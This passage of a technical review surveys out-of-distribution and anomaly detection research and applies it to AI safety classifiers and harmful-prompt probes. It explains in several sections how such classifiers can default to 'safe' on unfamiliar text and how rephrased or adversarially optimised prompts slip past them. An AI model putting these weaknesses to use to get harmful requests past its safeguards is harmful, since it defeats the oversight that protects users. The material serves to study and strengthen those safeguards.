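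Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten categories in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested it on all ten. Images from the familiar categories produced activations above 1 in about ten features, while images from the novel categories did so in about six. Vaze and colleagues had earlier found that novel images also produce activations with a smaller norm (the square root of the sum of the squared activations).

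These results do not show whether the missing features describe the object or its background. To find out, Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs that comes with outlines of the objects in them. They trained a network on eight categories, including dogs, boats and trains, and held out seven others, including cats, buses and sofas. They then blurred the object, but not the background, in each image from the eight training categories. A feature whose activation fell was detecting something present in the object, while one whose activation rose was detecting that something was absent from it.

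A novel object affected the network much as blurring did. In the image with the lowest maximum logit, the features that normally support a category by detecting something present contributed 6.23 less to the logit than in an average familiar image. Features that count against the category when something expected is absent lowered the logit by another 1.11. The remaining two kinds, which would matter most if the network were responding to unexpected content, together lowered it by only 0.18. Across all 857 novel images, missing supporting features accounted for nearly all the variation in the novelty score. Blurring leaves an object's outline intact, so the method may have overlooked features that respond only to outlines.

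Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions. One was that if the important features are those relevant to each category, the maximum logit should beat the Mahalanobis method, which uses all the features to measure how far an image's activations lie from the nearest category average. The maximum logit did better at separating novel from familiar CIFAR-10 images, with an AUROC of 0.883 against 0.597. This is fairly weak support, since irrelevant features could add noise to the distance even if a few of them responded to novelty.

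The other two results are more direct. Hiding a familiar object should make it look novel, and blurring the familiar PASCAL objects lowered the AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540, which is close to chance. Learning more features should improve detection, and adding 80 extra categories to a network that had to recognise ten raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the novelty score used only the logits of the original ten. Novel images still triggered fewer features than familiar ones in this network.

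### Novel objects that pass as familiar

If a low score means only that familiar features are missing, the classifier can miss a novel object when a familiar one is also in the image. Dietterich and Guyer point out that an image of a dog beside an unknown animal will have a high maximum logit because the dog triggers all the usual features. They suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately. A text classifier that recognises safe content could similarly miss one harmful instruction in a long, ordinary email.

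A single unfamiliar object can also pass as normal if it shares enough features with a known category. In *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023) describe a detector that should accept only rockets but also accepts some planes, which have similar features. They add a second score that measures how much of the input the network's computation leaves unexplained. Across eight benchmarks, the combined score averaged an AUROC of 95.3%, against 93.8% for the best earlier method, and it missed up to 40% fewer anomalies on the harder benchmarks.

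*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) more directly challenges the reliance on familiar features. The logit for "dog" is a weighted sum of the network's features. Many of the weights are close to zero because those features serve to recognise other categories. An unfamiliar object may therefore strongly trigger features that dogs never trigger, yet barely change the dog logit. Rabinowitz and colleagues call this the attenuation hypothesis. On this view, the network often holds evidence of novelty that its last layer discards.

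Their method, COSTARR, recovers this evidence by comparing an image's features, both before and after weighting, with the average for the predicted category. It multiplies the similarity by the normalised logit to give a score. One example compared images of a single ImageNet category with the unfamiliar images that the network had most confidently placed in it. The average logits were hard to tell apart, at 8.96 for the category's own images and 8.14 for the unfamiliar ones, but the COSTARR scores were 0.647 and 0.369.

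The gains on whole test sets were smaller. On NINCO, a set of images chosen to exclude ImageNet's categories, using COSTARR instead of the maximum logit raised accuracy at a threshold fixed in advance from 0.641 to 0.693 for ResNet-50, an older network, and from 0.723 to 0.788 for Hiera-H, a recent transformer. These results suggest that a network's features contain some sign of novelty. They do little to weaken the familiarity hypothesis as an account of logits, which an ordinary safety classifier uses to make its decision.

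However, Rabinowitz and colleagues also note that large activations can overwhelm small weights, giving an unfamiliar image a high logit for some known category. They find that novel images have smaller activation norms than familiar ones in some networks and larger norms in others, so the norm evidence from CIFAR-10 may not apply generally.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a classifier's uncertainty and the distance between its features are poor measures of whether an input is out-of-distribution. An unusual image can be easy to classify, and an ordinary one can be ambiguous. The paper finds that larger models, larger datasets and training on examples of outliers do not remove the resulting errors.

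### What the network outputs when little evidence remains

The constant guess towards which an ordinary classifier's outputs drift on unfamiliar inputs is what Kang and colleagues call the optimal constant solution (OCS). It is the single prediction that would minimise the average training loss if the network had to ignore its input:

f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σ L(f, y_i).

N is the number of training examples, y_i is the label of example i, and L is the loss.

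For a safety classifier trained with cross-entropy, this constant is easy to work out. If a proportion π of the training examples are unsafe, a classifier that gives every input the score p has an average loss of

−π ln p − (1 − π) ln(1 − p).

The derivative with respect to p is −π/p + (1 − π)/(1 − p), which is zero when p = π. The OCS is therefore the proportion of unsafe examples in the training data.

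Kang and colleagues tested the idea on eight datasets, seven of them image datasets. For example, they trained networks on photographs and tested them on sketches, or trained on skin images from one country and tested on images from another. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small model to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily that model could tell the two apart, the closer the main network's outputs were to the optimal constant solution (OCS). The trend held for convolutional networks and transformers, and for three loss functions.

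The evidence from text is thinner, since it comes from a single dataset of Amazon reviews and a small language model, DistilBERT. To make the shift larger, the test set included only reviews from new customers that the model had misclassified. Wrong answers tend to be less confident than right ones, so this selection may itself have moved the outputs closer to the constant.

The researchers also looked at why this happens. Each layer of a network multiplies the incoming activations by a matrix of weights, then adds biases, which are the same for every input. As images became more unfamiliar, this product shrank, especially in the later layers. The activations increasingly pointed in directions that the weights map to small values, so the biases had more influence on the output. When the researchers calculated the networks' output with all activations at a late layer set to zero, it closely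 matched the OCS.

This is the situation in the earlier worked example, where an input that triggers nothing gets the score sigmoid(b). For that score to equal π, b must be ln(π / (1 − π)), which is 0 for balanced data and about −2.2 if 10% of the examples are unsafe.

The biases may not match the label proportions. Kang and colleagues showed that the final bias of a simplified network depends only on the training examples closest to the decision boundary. If those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, the bias will approximate the OCS. But if a safety dataset is 90% safe overall and its borderline cases are evenly split between safe and unsafe, the bias might be close to zero.

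### Where the pattern breaks down

One of the two exceptions that Kang and colleagues report involves adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered to cause mistakes. When they applied a standard attack to a classifier of handwritten digits, the altered digits were less familiar than the originals, yet the outputs moved further from the constant and the activations grew. The attack had probably pushed the activations into line with the network's weights. An attacker who optimised a harmful prompt against a safety classifier might likewise produce strong evidence for "safe", rather than only removing the evidence for harm.

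The other exception is a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. When the researchers blurred the faces, the network's outputs moved towards the constant as expected. When they added impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, the network predicted higher ages instead. They suspect it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. So an unfamiliar input can trigger a learned feature by accident, and the output then depends on which feature it triggers.

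Only some types of network drift towards a constant output far from their training data. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compute x² for values of x between −3 and 3, then tested them far outside that range. At x = 200, a network with GELU units (a type common in transformers) gave about 1,100 instead of 40,000. Its output was rising in a nearly straight line and would have kept growing with x. Rocha and colleagues conclude that networks with few inputs, unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers diverge in this way. Networks drift towards a constant when they have high-dimensional inputs, normalisation layers that limit the activations, or a softmax output, which must stay between 0 and 1.

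Most text classifiers resemble the second group, so a constant default is plausible for them. But the score drifts to the constant, π, only if the evidence shrinks. If the number that enters the sigmoid keeps growing in magnitude, the score approaches 0 or 1 instead, and Rocha and colleagues cite earlier work showing that some networks become arbitrarily confident far from their training data. They add that a plausible constant is in some respects more dangerous than a diverging output because it arouses less suspicion.

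### How the threshold can make "safe" the default

Suppose a safety classifier flags any request that scores at least 0.9, and an unfamiliar harmful request triggers none of its features. The request scores about 0.5 if the training data were balanced and about 0.1 if they were 90% safe, so it passes in both cases. An unfamiliar harmless request would also pass.

| Training data | Score when nothing is triggered | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.9 |
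|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% safe | 0.50 | Flags | Flags | Passes |
| 90% safe | 0.10 | Flags | Passes | Passes |
| 5% safe | 0.95 | Flags | Flags | Flags |

The threshold alone can therefore make "safe" the default, just as a low threshold made "harm" the default for the two-sided classifier in the earlier worked example.

This is an inference from image classifiers and one small text model. No experiment described here measured the constant in a safety classifier. One way to test it would be to train the same classifier on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, then check whether its scores on unfamiliar text change with the proportion.

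Real requests will usually activate some of the classifier's features. To reach a score of 0.9, the evidence for harm must exceed ln 9 − b, where b is the bias term. That is about 2.2 for the balanced classifier and 4.4 for the one trained on 90% safe data. Suppose a harm feature normally adds 3, but an unfamiliar phrasing activates it at half strength, so it adds only 1.5. The balanced classifier then gives the request a score of 0.82, and the other gives it 0.33. Both scores are below a threshold of 0.9, so both classifiers miss the request even though the feature added evidence of harm.

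*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested three methods for detecting novel images, using classifiers whose most common category had 100 times as many training examples as the rarest. All three tended to accept novel images as members of the common categories and to reject images from the rare categories as novel. If safety classifiers behave similarly, those trained mostly on safe examples, as in the 90%-safe case, will tend to treat unfamiliar text of any kind as safe. The result may not carry over, because the image classifiers had ten categories and a safety classifier has two.

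For guard models built on large language models, the relevant proportion may be the share of unfamiliar training examples that are labelled harmful. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's language model Llama 2 7B to judge whether answers to questions were correct. In every version of the training data, half of the answers to familiar questions were correct. The answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct in one version and all wrong in another. As new test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions shifted towards "correct" and the second's towards "wrong".

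So the default followed the labels of the unfamiliar training examples, not the average over the whole dataset. If a guard model's training data were 90% safe overall, but 80% of the unfamiliar examples were jailbreaks labeled unsafe, the model's constant predicted probability of "unsafe" for unfamiliar text might be 0.8 instead of 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 would make "unsafe" the default, while a threshold of 0.9 would still make it "safe". In the Llama experiments, however, "unfamiliar" meant that a question required knowledge the model lacked. A guard model may respond differently to a request in an odd format or a new style.

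Developers can also choose the default through the loss function. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained an image classifier to predict the reward for each possible action. The reward was +1 for naming the right category out of ten, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The best constant prediction for naming any one category is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so abstaining has the higher predicted reward when evidence is missing. The network abstained more often as the images became noisier. A standard classifier with similar results on familiar images almost never abstained.

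The same approach could make a safety classifier cautious. Suppose passing a safe request scores 1, passing a harmful one scores −20 and flagging either scores 0. With 90% safe training data, the constant for passing is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so the classifier would flag a request that triggered nothing. If passing a harmful request scored −4 instead, the constant would be 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and the classifier would pass it. In either case, it would treat unfamiliar harmless requests the same way as unfamiliar harmful ones.

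## Anomaly detectors trained with a few known kinds of anomaly

Developers of safety classifiers usually have examples of only some harms. Engineers have the same problem when they build anomaly detectors, which flag inputs that differ from normal data, such as fraudulent payments or readings from a failing machine. They may have examples of past fraud, for instance, but not of the new kinds that will appear later. Training on known anomalies sometimes helps a detector catch different ones, but it can also make the detector worse at catching them than if it had been trained without any anomalies.

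### Three ways to train a detector

With normal data alone, engineers can use one-class learning. Deep SVDD, for example, is a neural-network version of the sphere method described earlier. A network φ maps each input x to a point, and training pulls the points for the n normal examples towards a fixed centre c by minimising

(1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖².

The anomaly score is the squared distance from c. Training uses no anomalies, so the method works only if anomalies happen to be further from c than normal data.

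Engineers who also have a few labelled anomalies can push these away from the centre. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, give a loss for this called hypersphere classification, with the centre at zero. If d = ‖φ(x)‖², the loss is

d for a normal example and −ln(1 − e^(−d)) for an anomaly.

The loss is cross-entropy with e^(−d) as the probability that the input is normal. At d = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 for a normal example and 2.35 for an anomaly. At d = 3, it is 3 for a normal example and 0.05 for an anomaly. Anomalies of a kind missing from the training data contribute nothing to the loss, so they could have any value of d.

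Outlier exposure instead uses a large, varied collection of unrelated data, such as random web images, as stand-ins for anomalies. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, applied it to classifiers that sort normal data into k categories. Their training minimises

E[−ln f_y(x)] + λ E[−(1/k) Σⱼ ln fⱼ(x′)],

where x is a normal example with correct category y, x′ is an outlier, fⱼ is the probability the classifier gives to category j, and λ sets the weight of the outliers. The second term is smallest when the classifier gives every category the same probability. Training therefore penalises confidence on outliers, and low confidence then serves as the sign of an anomaly. If there is only one normal class, engineers can simply train an ordinary two-class classifier to separate it from the outliers.

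### When labelled anomalies make detection worse

Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, compared two detectors trained only on normal data with four that also used labelled anomalies. They call the first group semi-supervised and the second supervised, although other researchers use "semi-supervised" for the second. Their three datasets were small greyscale pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), satellite measurements of soil, and recordings of mobile-phone spectrum with and without misuse.

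Each experiment used one class as normal and another as the labelled anomaly, and measured recall on every abnormal class separately. Each detector used a threshold that flagged 5% of normal inputs. In the clothing experiments, the normal class was tops, with 6,000 training images, and the labelled anomalies were 600 images of shirts, sneakers or a mixture of the two. The table compares Deep SVDD with Deep SAD, an extension that pushes labelled anomalies away from the centre.

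| Test class | Tops only | Tops and shirts | Tops and sneakers | Tops and an equal mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trouser | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

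Adding labelled shirts made the detector much better at catching coats and pullovers but much worse at catching boots, sneakers and trousers. These changes nearly cancelled out, so average recall over the eight classes other than shirts rose only from 38% to 40%. Adding sneakers had almost no downside. The mixture restored recall on footwear, but the detector still missed nearly all the trousers.

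Ye and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how closely the labelled anomalies resemble normal data. Shirts look like tops, so the network has to change its scoring a great deal to separate them, and this affects other classes unevenly. Sneakers already look different from tops, so the network has to change its scoring less.

The spectrum data showed the same pattern. One kind of misuse, a narrowband signal, closely resembled normal use. Training on it raised recall on the two narrowband classes from almost zero to 99% and 93%, but lowered recall on the two wideband classes from 99% to 38% and 50%. Training on a wideband signal caused no such drop, but recall on narrowband signals stayed at 6% or less.

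The satellite data fit the broad pattern less well. With very damp grey soil as normal and damp grey soil as the labelled anomaly, recall rose from 67% to 92% on red soil but fell from 96% to 80% on cotton crop. The type of detector also mattered. An autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct normal inputs, and flags any input it reconstructs badly. Adding shirts to the training of one such detector reduced its recall on boots only from 98% to 90%, though recall on trousers fell from 59% to 7%. The broad pattern held across the detectors, but apart from the mixtures, the evidence for it comes from only six choices of labelled anomaly, two per dataset.

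A developer needs examples of the anomalies missing from training to discover such a loss. Ye and colleagues show that the number of validation examples sufficient to estimate the change in recall to within ε grows roughly as 1/(α²ε²), where α is the proportion of anomalies among them. For a given ε, halving α therefore roughly quadruples that number.

### A classifier that learned about blue digits

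Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024), in *Reimagining Anomalies*, give a simpler example, using handwritten digits in seven colours. The normal data were all red digits, plus the digit 1 in any colour. A green 7 was therefore an anomaly, but a green 1 was not.

They first trained a two-class classifier with outlier exposure, using coloured handwritten letters as the outliers, and it reached an AUROC of 0.98. They then trained a classifier on the same normal data but with only the blue anomalies as the abnormal class, and the AUROC fell to 0.75. If the second classifier ranked blue anomalies almost perfectly, its AUROC on the other colours would have been about 0.70.

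To see what each classifier had learned, the researchers trained a generator to alter anomalies until the classifier scored them as normal. For the classifier trained with letters, the generator correctly turned anomalies into red digits or ones. For the other classifier, the generator's results were roughly sensible for a blue zero but not for a cyan five or a yellow eight. The researchers conclude that this classifier had learned to treat blue as anomalous. That rule alone would not have fit the training data, because blue ones were normal, but "blue and not a one" would have fit. A classifier with that rule would recognise only the known anomalies and treat everything else as normal.

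Liznerski and colleagues see this as a reason to use specialised anomaly-detection methods. But both classifiers were trained with the same two-class loss, so the difference came from the examples. The letters appeared in every colour, which gave the first classifier a much better sample of possible anomalies.

### Broad outliers and ordinary classifiers

Ruff and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier can detect anomalies very well if it is trained with suitable outliers. They took each of the ten CIFAR-10 categories in turn as normal and treated the other nine as anomalies. The training outliers were web images from a collection that excluded the CIFAR images. Among methods trained on normal data alone, Deep SVDD had an average AUROC of 0.648 and the best method reached 0.901. With outliers, hypersphere classification reached 0.959 and the ordinary two-class classifier reached 0.961.

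On 30 ImageNet categories, the two-class classifier reached 0.977, against 0.857 for the best earlier method. It needed only 64 random outliers to beat the earlier methods. Outliers from a single category could be enough. For example, a network trained to distinguish cars from beavers was competitive at detecting things that are not cars, even though the test contained no beavers.

This seems to conflict with the clothing results, where training with one kind of labelled anomaly sometimes made detection worse. Ruff and colleagues suggest that natural photographs are unusually informative because they contain detail at many scales, from fine texture to overall shape. AUROC dropped quickly when the researchers blurred the outliers. Hypersphere classification beat the ordinary classifier on handwritten digits, which have little fine detail.

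Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, found the same limit on Fashion-MNIST, the dataset with the tops and shirts. Ordinary classifiers needed many outliers, whereas one-class methods could be competitive with just one outlier. But a one-class loss does not remove the danger, since hypersphere classification trained with shirts caught only 27% of boots in Ye and colleagues' experiment.

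The choice of outliers also matters in other ways. Hendrycks and colleagues used normal images with added noise as outliers, but the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new anomalies. Using more categories of outlier images helped, though most of the gain came from the first 30. *RODEO* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.873 on CIFAR-10 with ImageNet photographs as outliers, but only 0.618 on head CT scans. Outliers adapted to the scans raised the head CT score to 0.873.

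Outlier exposure also works on text, at least for detecting a change of source. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on newsgroup posts, questions or film reviews, with Wikipedia sentences as outliers, and tested them on text from other datasets. Outlier exposure raised AUROC from 0.827 to 0.977 for the newsgroup classifier and from 0.616 to 0.893 for the film-review classifier. They had to make the Wikipedia text more like the normal text because, they suggest, the network could otherwise separate the two by easy cues, much as Fomin's classifier could identify a dataset by its format.

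### Recent tests on unseen anomalies

Detectors designed to learn from a few labelled anomalies still generalise poorly to unseen types. Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*, compared 36 methods on 61 datasets. In one experiment on tabular data, the known anomalies were far from the normal data and the unseen ones were close to it. The specialised detectors did best when every test anomaly was of a known type, but fell behind general-purpose classifiers, including models pretrained for tabular data, as the proportion of unseen types grew. One specialised detector, DevNet, gave scores near zero to unseen anomalies, even those close to known ones.

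*IMPACT* (2026), which studies time-series data, reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.971 on a known type of anomaly but 0.607 on unseen types. The paper's proposed method reached 0.996 and 0.755 on the same test, so a detector that does well on known anomalies does not have to do badly on unseen ones.

Wang (2026), in *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data*, tested methods for detecting equipment faults at ATLAS, a particle detector at CERN. Wang added eight types of simulated fault to real data, then left each type out of training in turn. For comparison, Wang also scanned the same data for unusual patterns, with no training on faults. The table gives recall at a false positive rate of 1%.

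| Faults used in training | Known types | Unseen types |
|---|---|---|
| None (the scan) | 25% | 25% |
| Catalogue of known types | 43% | 18% |
| Catalogue plus generic faults | 40% | 34% |
| Generic faults only | Not applicable | 36% |

Training on the catalogue made the detector better than the scan at catching known faults but worse at catching unseen ones. Adding generic faults (random losses, excesses and shifts in energy scale) nearly doubled recall on unseen types and lowered it by three percentage points on known types. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) also recommends adding synthetic anomalies to the known ones, and supports this with theory and tests on five real datasets.

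Some of the misses were severe faults. The catalogue-trained detector caught every strong "hot spot" (a false signal at a fixed place) when it had trained on that type, but only 54% when it had not. Wang suggests that the only deviations this large in the remaining training data were harmless oddities, so the classifier scored large deviations as benign. Adding generic faults fixed this, but these faults involved the same broad mechanisms as the catalogue, so the "unseen" types were new patterns rather than entirely new kinds of failure.

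### How harmful text differs from anomalies

A safety classifier could have the same problem as the detector trained on shirts. If developers add training examples of harmful chemistry requests that look almost identical to legitimate ones, and add many of them, the classifier might get better at catching similar requests but worse at catching fraud or threats. No experiment described here tests this on harmful text, but developers could check by measuring recall on each kind of harm before and after adding the examples, at the same false positive rate.

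The comparison is weaker in other respects. Anomaly detectors usually assume that anomalies lie outside the regions where normal data are concentrated, but harmful text is often close to ordinary text. *TAD-Bench* (2025) applied anomaly detectors to text embeddings from language models. The detectors identified spam well, probably because of features such as web addresses and repetition, but their AUROC rarely exceeded 0.6 on hate speech and offensive language.

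Anomaly benchmarks also count every departure from the normal class as an anomaly. If cars are normal, a detector is right to flag a horse. But a safety classifier has to pass harmless text on unfamiliar subjects, which these benchmarks do not test. There is some evidence that training on broad outliers can make this harder. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved the detection of new categories on most benchmarks but lowered accuracy in naming familiar objects in altered conditions by over 10%. This result does not show a rise in false alarms.

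Suitable outliers are also harder to find for harm. Almost any random photograph is a valid example of "not a car", but random web text is mostly harmless, so labelling it unsafe would train a classifier to flag ordinary writing. Developers need examples that are varied and harmful, so adding more types of failure to a guard model's training data is a closer equivalent.

Finally, people often disguise harmful prompts as normal ones, which does not happen with machine faults. *RODEO* includes tests in which an attacker makes small changes to images to mislead the detector. With ImageNet outliers, AUROC fell from 0.873 to 0.693 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.646 to zero on photographs of manufactured goods. An AUROC of zero means that every anomaly scored below every normal image. Attackers cannot adjust words as finely as pixels, but they can rephrase a request until the classifier lets it through.

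## Harmful-prompt probes tested on new datasets

Probes for harmful prompts can fail on new data, much as anomaly detectors do on new kinds of anomaly. One probe in *False Sense of Security* caught none of the harmful prompts in a new dataset.

### Building a probe from the last token

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of activations for each token at every layer. A token's activations can draw on all the tokens before it, so those of the last token can reflect the whole prompt. For a prompt p with T tokens and a model with L layers, the probe's input is

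r = h_T^L(p),

the activations of the last token at the last layer. The researchers left the language model unchanged and trained a support vector machine on these lists of numbers. This kind of classifier places its boundary so as to leave the widest possible gap between the two classes.

They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset and tested it on a held-out fifth of the prompts, which gave the accuracies above 98% mentioned earlier. They then tested some of the probes on three datasets not used in training. HarmBench and AdvBench contain harmful requests, and Dolly contains harmless ones. The table shows results for the probes trained on harmful prompts from ForbiddenQuestions and harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of general-purpose instructions.

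| Model whose activations the probe read | Dolly wrongly flagged | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.4% | 7.5% | 11.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.8% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

These probes labelled 89–95% of Dolly correctly but caught at most 7.5% of HarmBench. Probes whose harmful training examples came from another dataset, BeaverTailsEval, caught more of HarmBench (10.5–30.5%) but wrongly flagged 12–21% of Dolly. Larger language models did not help consistently, and neither did reading a different layer. Even probes reading the first layer, where a model has barely begun to combine the words, reached 94–98% accuracy on familiar data.

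### A safe default or a rule about questions

One possible explanation is that the probe labels prompts safe by default, so it passes both HarmBench and Dolly prompts because they trigger none of the features it learned from ForbiddenQuestions.

Another possible explanation is that the probe learned to tell questions from instructions. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions such as "How can I commit insurance fraud?", while Alpaca consists largely of instructions. The harmful label in ForbiddenQuestions also covers requests for professional advice, including "What is the best remedy for my insomnia?", so its prompts may be more consistently questions than dangerous. A probe that reads the last token may even be reading the question mark, if nothing follows it. AdvBench consists of direct instructions, and HarmBench prompts take a similar form. One HarmBench prompt, quoted in *Measuring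 the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026), begins "Provide me advice for how to buy things". A probe that had learned to flag questions would miss such prompts, however harmful they were.

Dolly counts against the simplest version of this explanation, that the probes flag every question. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote its prompts, and the first few include questions such as when Virgin Australia started operating. TensorFlow's description of the dataset lists open and closed question answering among its tasks, alongside brainstorming, classification and summarization. A probe that flagged every question would have flagged far more than 5–11% of Dolly.

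A safe default does not fully explain the results either, because with six of the seven models, the probe flagged Dolly more often than HarmBench. If it had found no signs of harm in either dataset, it would have flagged both at the same rate, and if it had detected even a little of the harm, it would have flagged HarmBench more often. Moving the threshold might raise recall, but a badly placed threshold alone would not make the probe flag HarmBench less often than Dolly. The probe probably treated something about the HarmBench prompts as evidence for "safe", plausibly their resemblance to Alpaca's instructions.

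The most likely account combines the two explanations. The probe may have learned some of the harmful questions' vocabulary and typical phrasings, such as "How can I" and "Can you provide". Factual questions in Dolly mostly lack these, so the probe doesn't flag them. Rewriting HarmBench as questions and running the same probes again would test this directly, but the researchers did not report doing so.

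### Replacing the harmful words, then the phrasing

The researchers compared the probes with naive Bayes classifiers, which use counts of single words or short word sequences to estimate how likely a prompt is to be harmful. The classifiers' accuracy on familiar data was 84–100%, and mostly above 95%. Wording alone is therefore nearly enough to separate the datasets, though this does not show that the probes use the same wording.

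A more direct test changed the content of harmful prompts but kept their structure. The researchers had GPT-4o replace dangerous terms with harmless ones, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread", and then paraphrase the cleaned prompts. They had trained the probes on the original harmful prompts and on Alpaca.

The cleaned prompts are harmless, so low accuracy on them means many false alarms. One probe scored 24.4% on the cleaned AdvBench prompts, which means it wrongly flagged about three quarters of them as harmful.

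| Model | Source of the prompts | Cleaned prompts wrongly flagged | Paraphrased prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The phrasing of a harmful prompt was therefore usually enough to trigger the probes, even without harmful content. The content also had some effect, since the probes had classified about 99% of the original data correctly but classified roughly a quarter of the prompts as harmless once the dangerous words were replaced.

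The evidence from the paraphrases is incomplete, because a probe that labeled anything in an unfamiliar style as harmless would label them harmless too. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to paraphrase the harmful originals as well and check whether the probes still caught them.

Trigger words can also cause false alarms. The probes wrongly flagged 40–80% of the 250 harmless prompts in the XSTest benchmark that look dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process". *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) gives examples in which keywords led most of the probes tested to mistake discussion of game strategy for harmful intent.

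Together, these results are consistent with a probe that combines a shortcut (detecting certain phrasings and trigger words) with a safe default (treating most other text as safe).

### Harm directions that transfer to new datasets

Other probes have transferred much better. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted probes to 12 small models from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts. The simplest method averages the activations for each class and takes the direction from one average to the other:

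w = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖.

A prompt's score is the dot product of its activations with w, so it is high when the activations lie far along the harmful direction. Llorente-Saguer got one list of activations per prompt by taking the highest value of each activation over all the tokens (max-pooling) instead of reading only the last token.

Llorente-Saguer also removed a punctuation shortcut before fitting the probes. AdvBench prompts all ended in a full stop and Alpaca prompts almost never did, so a classifier using only the final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99. This shortcut could have affected the AdvBench probes in *False Sense of Security*, but it cannot explain all the false alarms there, because the cleaned HarmBench prompts caused about as many as the AdvBench ones, and HarmBench prompts had no final full stops in Llorente-Saguer's copy.

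Three ways of fitting the direction all had an average AUROC above 0.96. Recall at a false positive rate of 1% varied more.

| Method | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Direction optimised to rank harmful prompts higher | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Difference between class averages | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Angle from an optimised direction | 0.962 | 60.7% |

The probes therefore missed between 20% and 39% of harmful prompts at this strict setting. Latent Guard, another activation-based detector, had an AUROC of 0.959 and a recall of 57.6% on the same test.

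The optimised direction also worked on harmful datasets absent from training. Its average AUROC was 0.961 on HarmBench versus Alpaca, and 0.962 for JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests. This makes it unlikely that the probe learned only features specific to its training set. But AdvBench and HarmBench both consist largely of instructions, so this transfer did not test whether the probe could still recognise harm when prompts changed from questions to instructions.

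AUROC was slightly higher against XSTest than against Alpaca for all three harmful datasets (0.979 compared with 0.961 for HarmBench, for example), even though XSTest's prompts resemble harmful ones in vocabulary and so should be harder to distinguish from them. This suggests that the form of the prompts still helped. XSTest consists mostly of questions, which may have made its prompts easier to tell from harmful instructions.

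Llorente-Saguer also found that the harm direction depends on how the researcher extracts the activations. On four chat models, the direction from max-pooling was on average 73° from the direction from the last token of the formatted prompt, even at the same layer. Directions 90° apart would have nothing in common. Both directions separated harmful from harmless prompts well, with average AUROCs of about 0.99.

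Removing the last-token direction from the activations lowered the AUROC of last-token probes by 0.19–0.40, even after refitting, but changed the AUROC of max-pooled probes by at most 0.02. So a probe can find a direction that reliably separates two datasets without finding the feature the model uses to recognise harm. These measurements don't show whether the two directions reflect different features or different views of one feature.

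### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

None of these datasets shows whether a probe has learned only which topics are dangerous. To test this, Schwarz built 450 matched pairs of requests, or twins, for *The Entanglement Wall* (2026). For example, one request might ask for help deploying malware and the other for help analysing it after an attack. Language models wrote the candidates, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled each pair by hand.

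Schwarz adapted Llorente-Saguer's mean-difference probe, again training it on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts. Schwarz set the threshold at the fifth percentile of the scores of another 100 AdvBench prompts, so about 95% of AdvBench prompts would score above it. The table gives the results on the main set of 70 pairs. The first column of AUROCs is from a broad test comparing AdvBench with XSTest.

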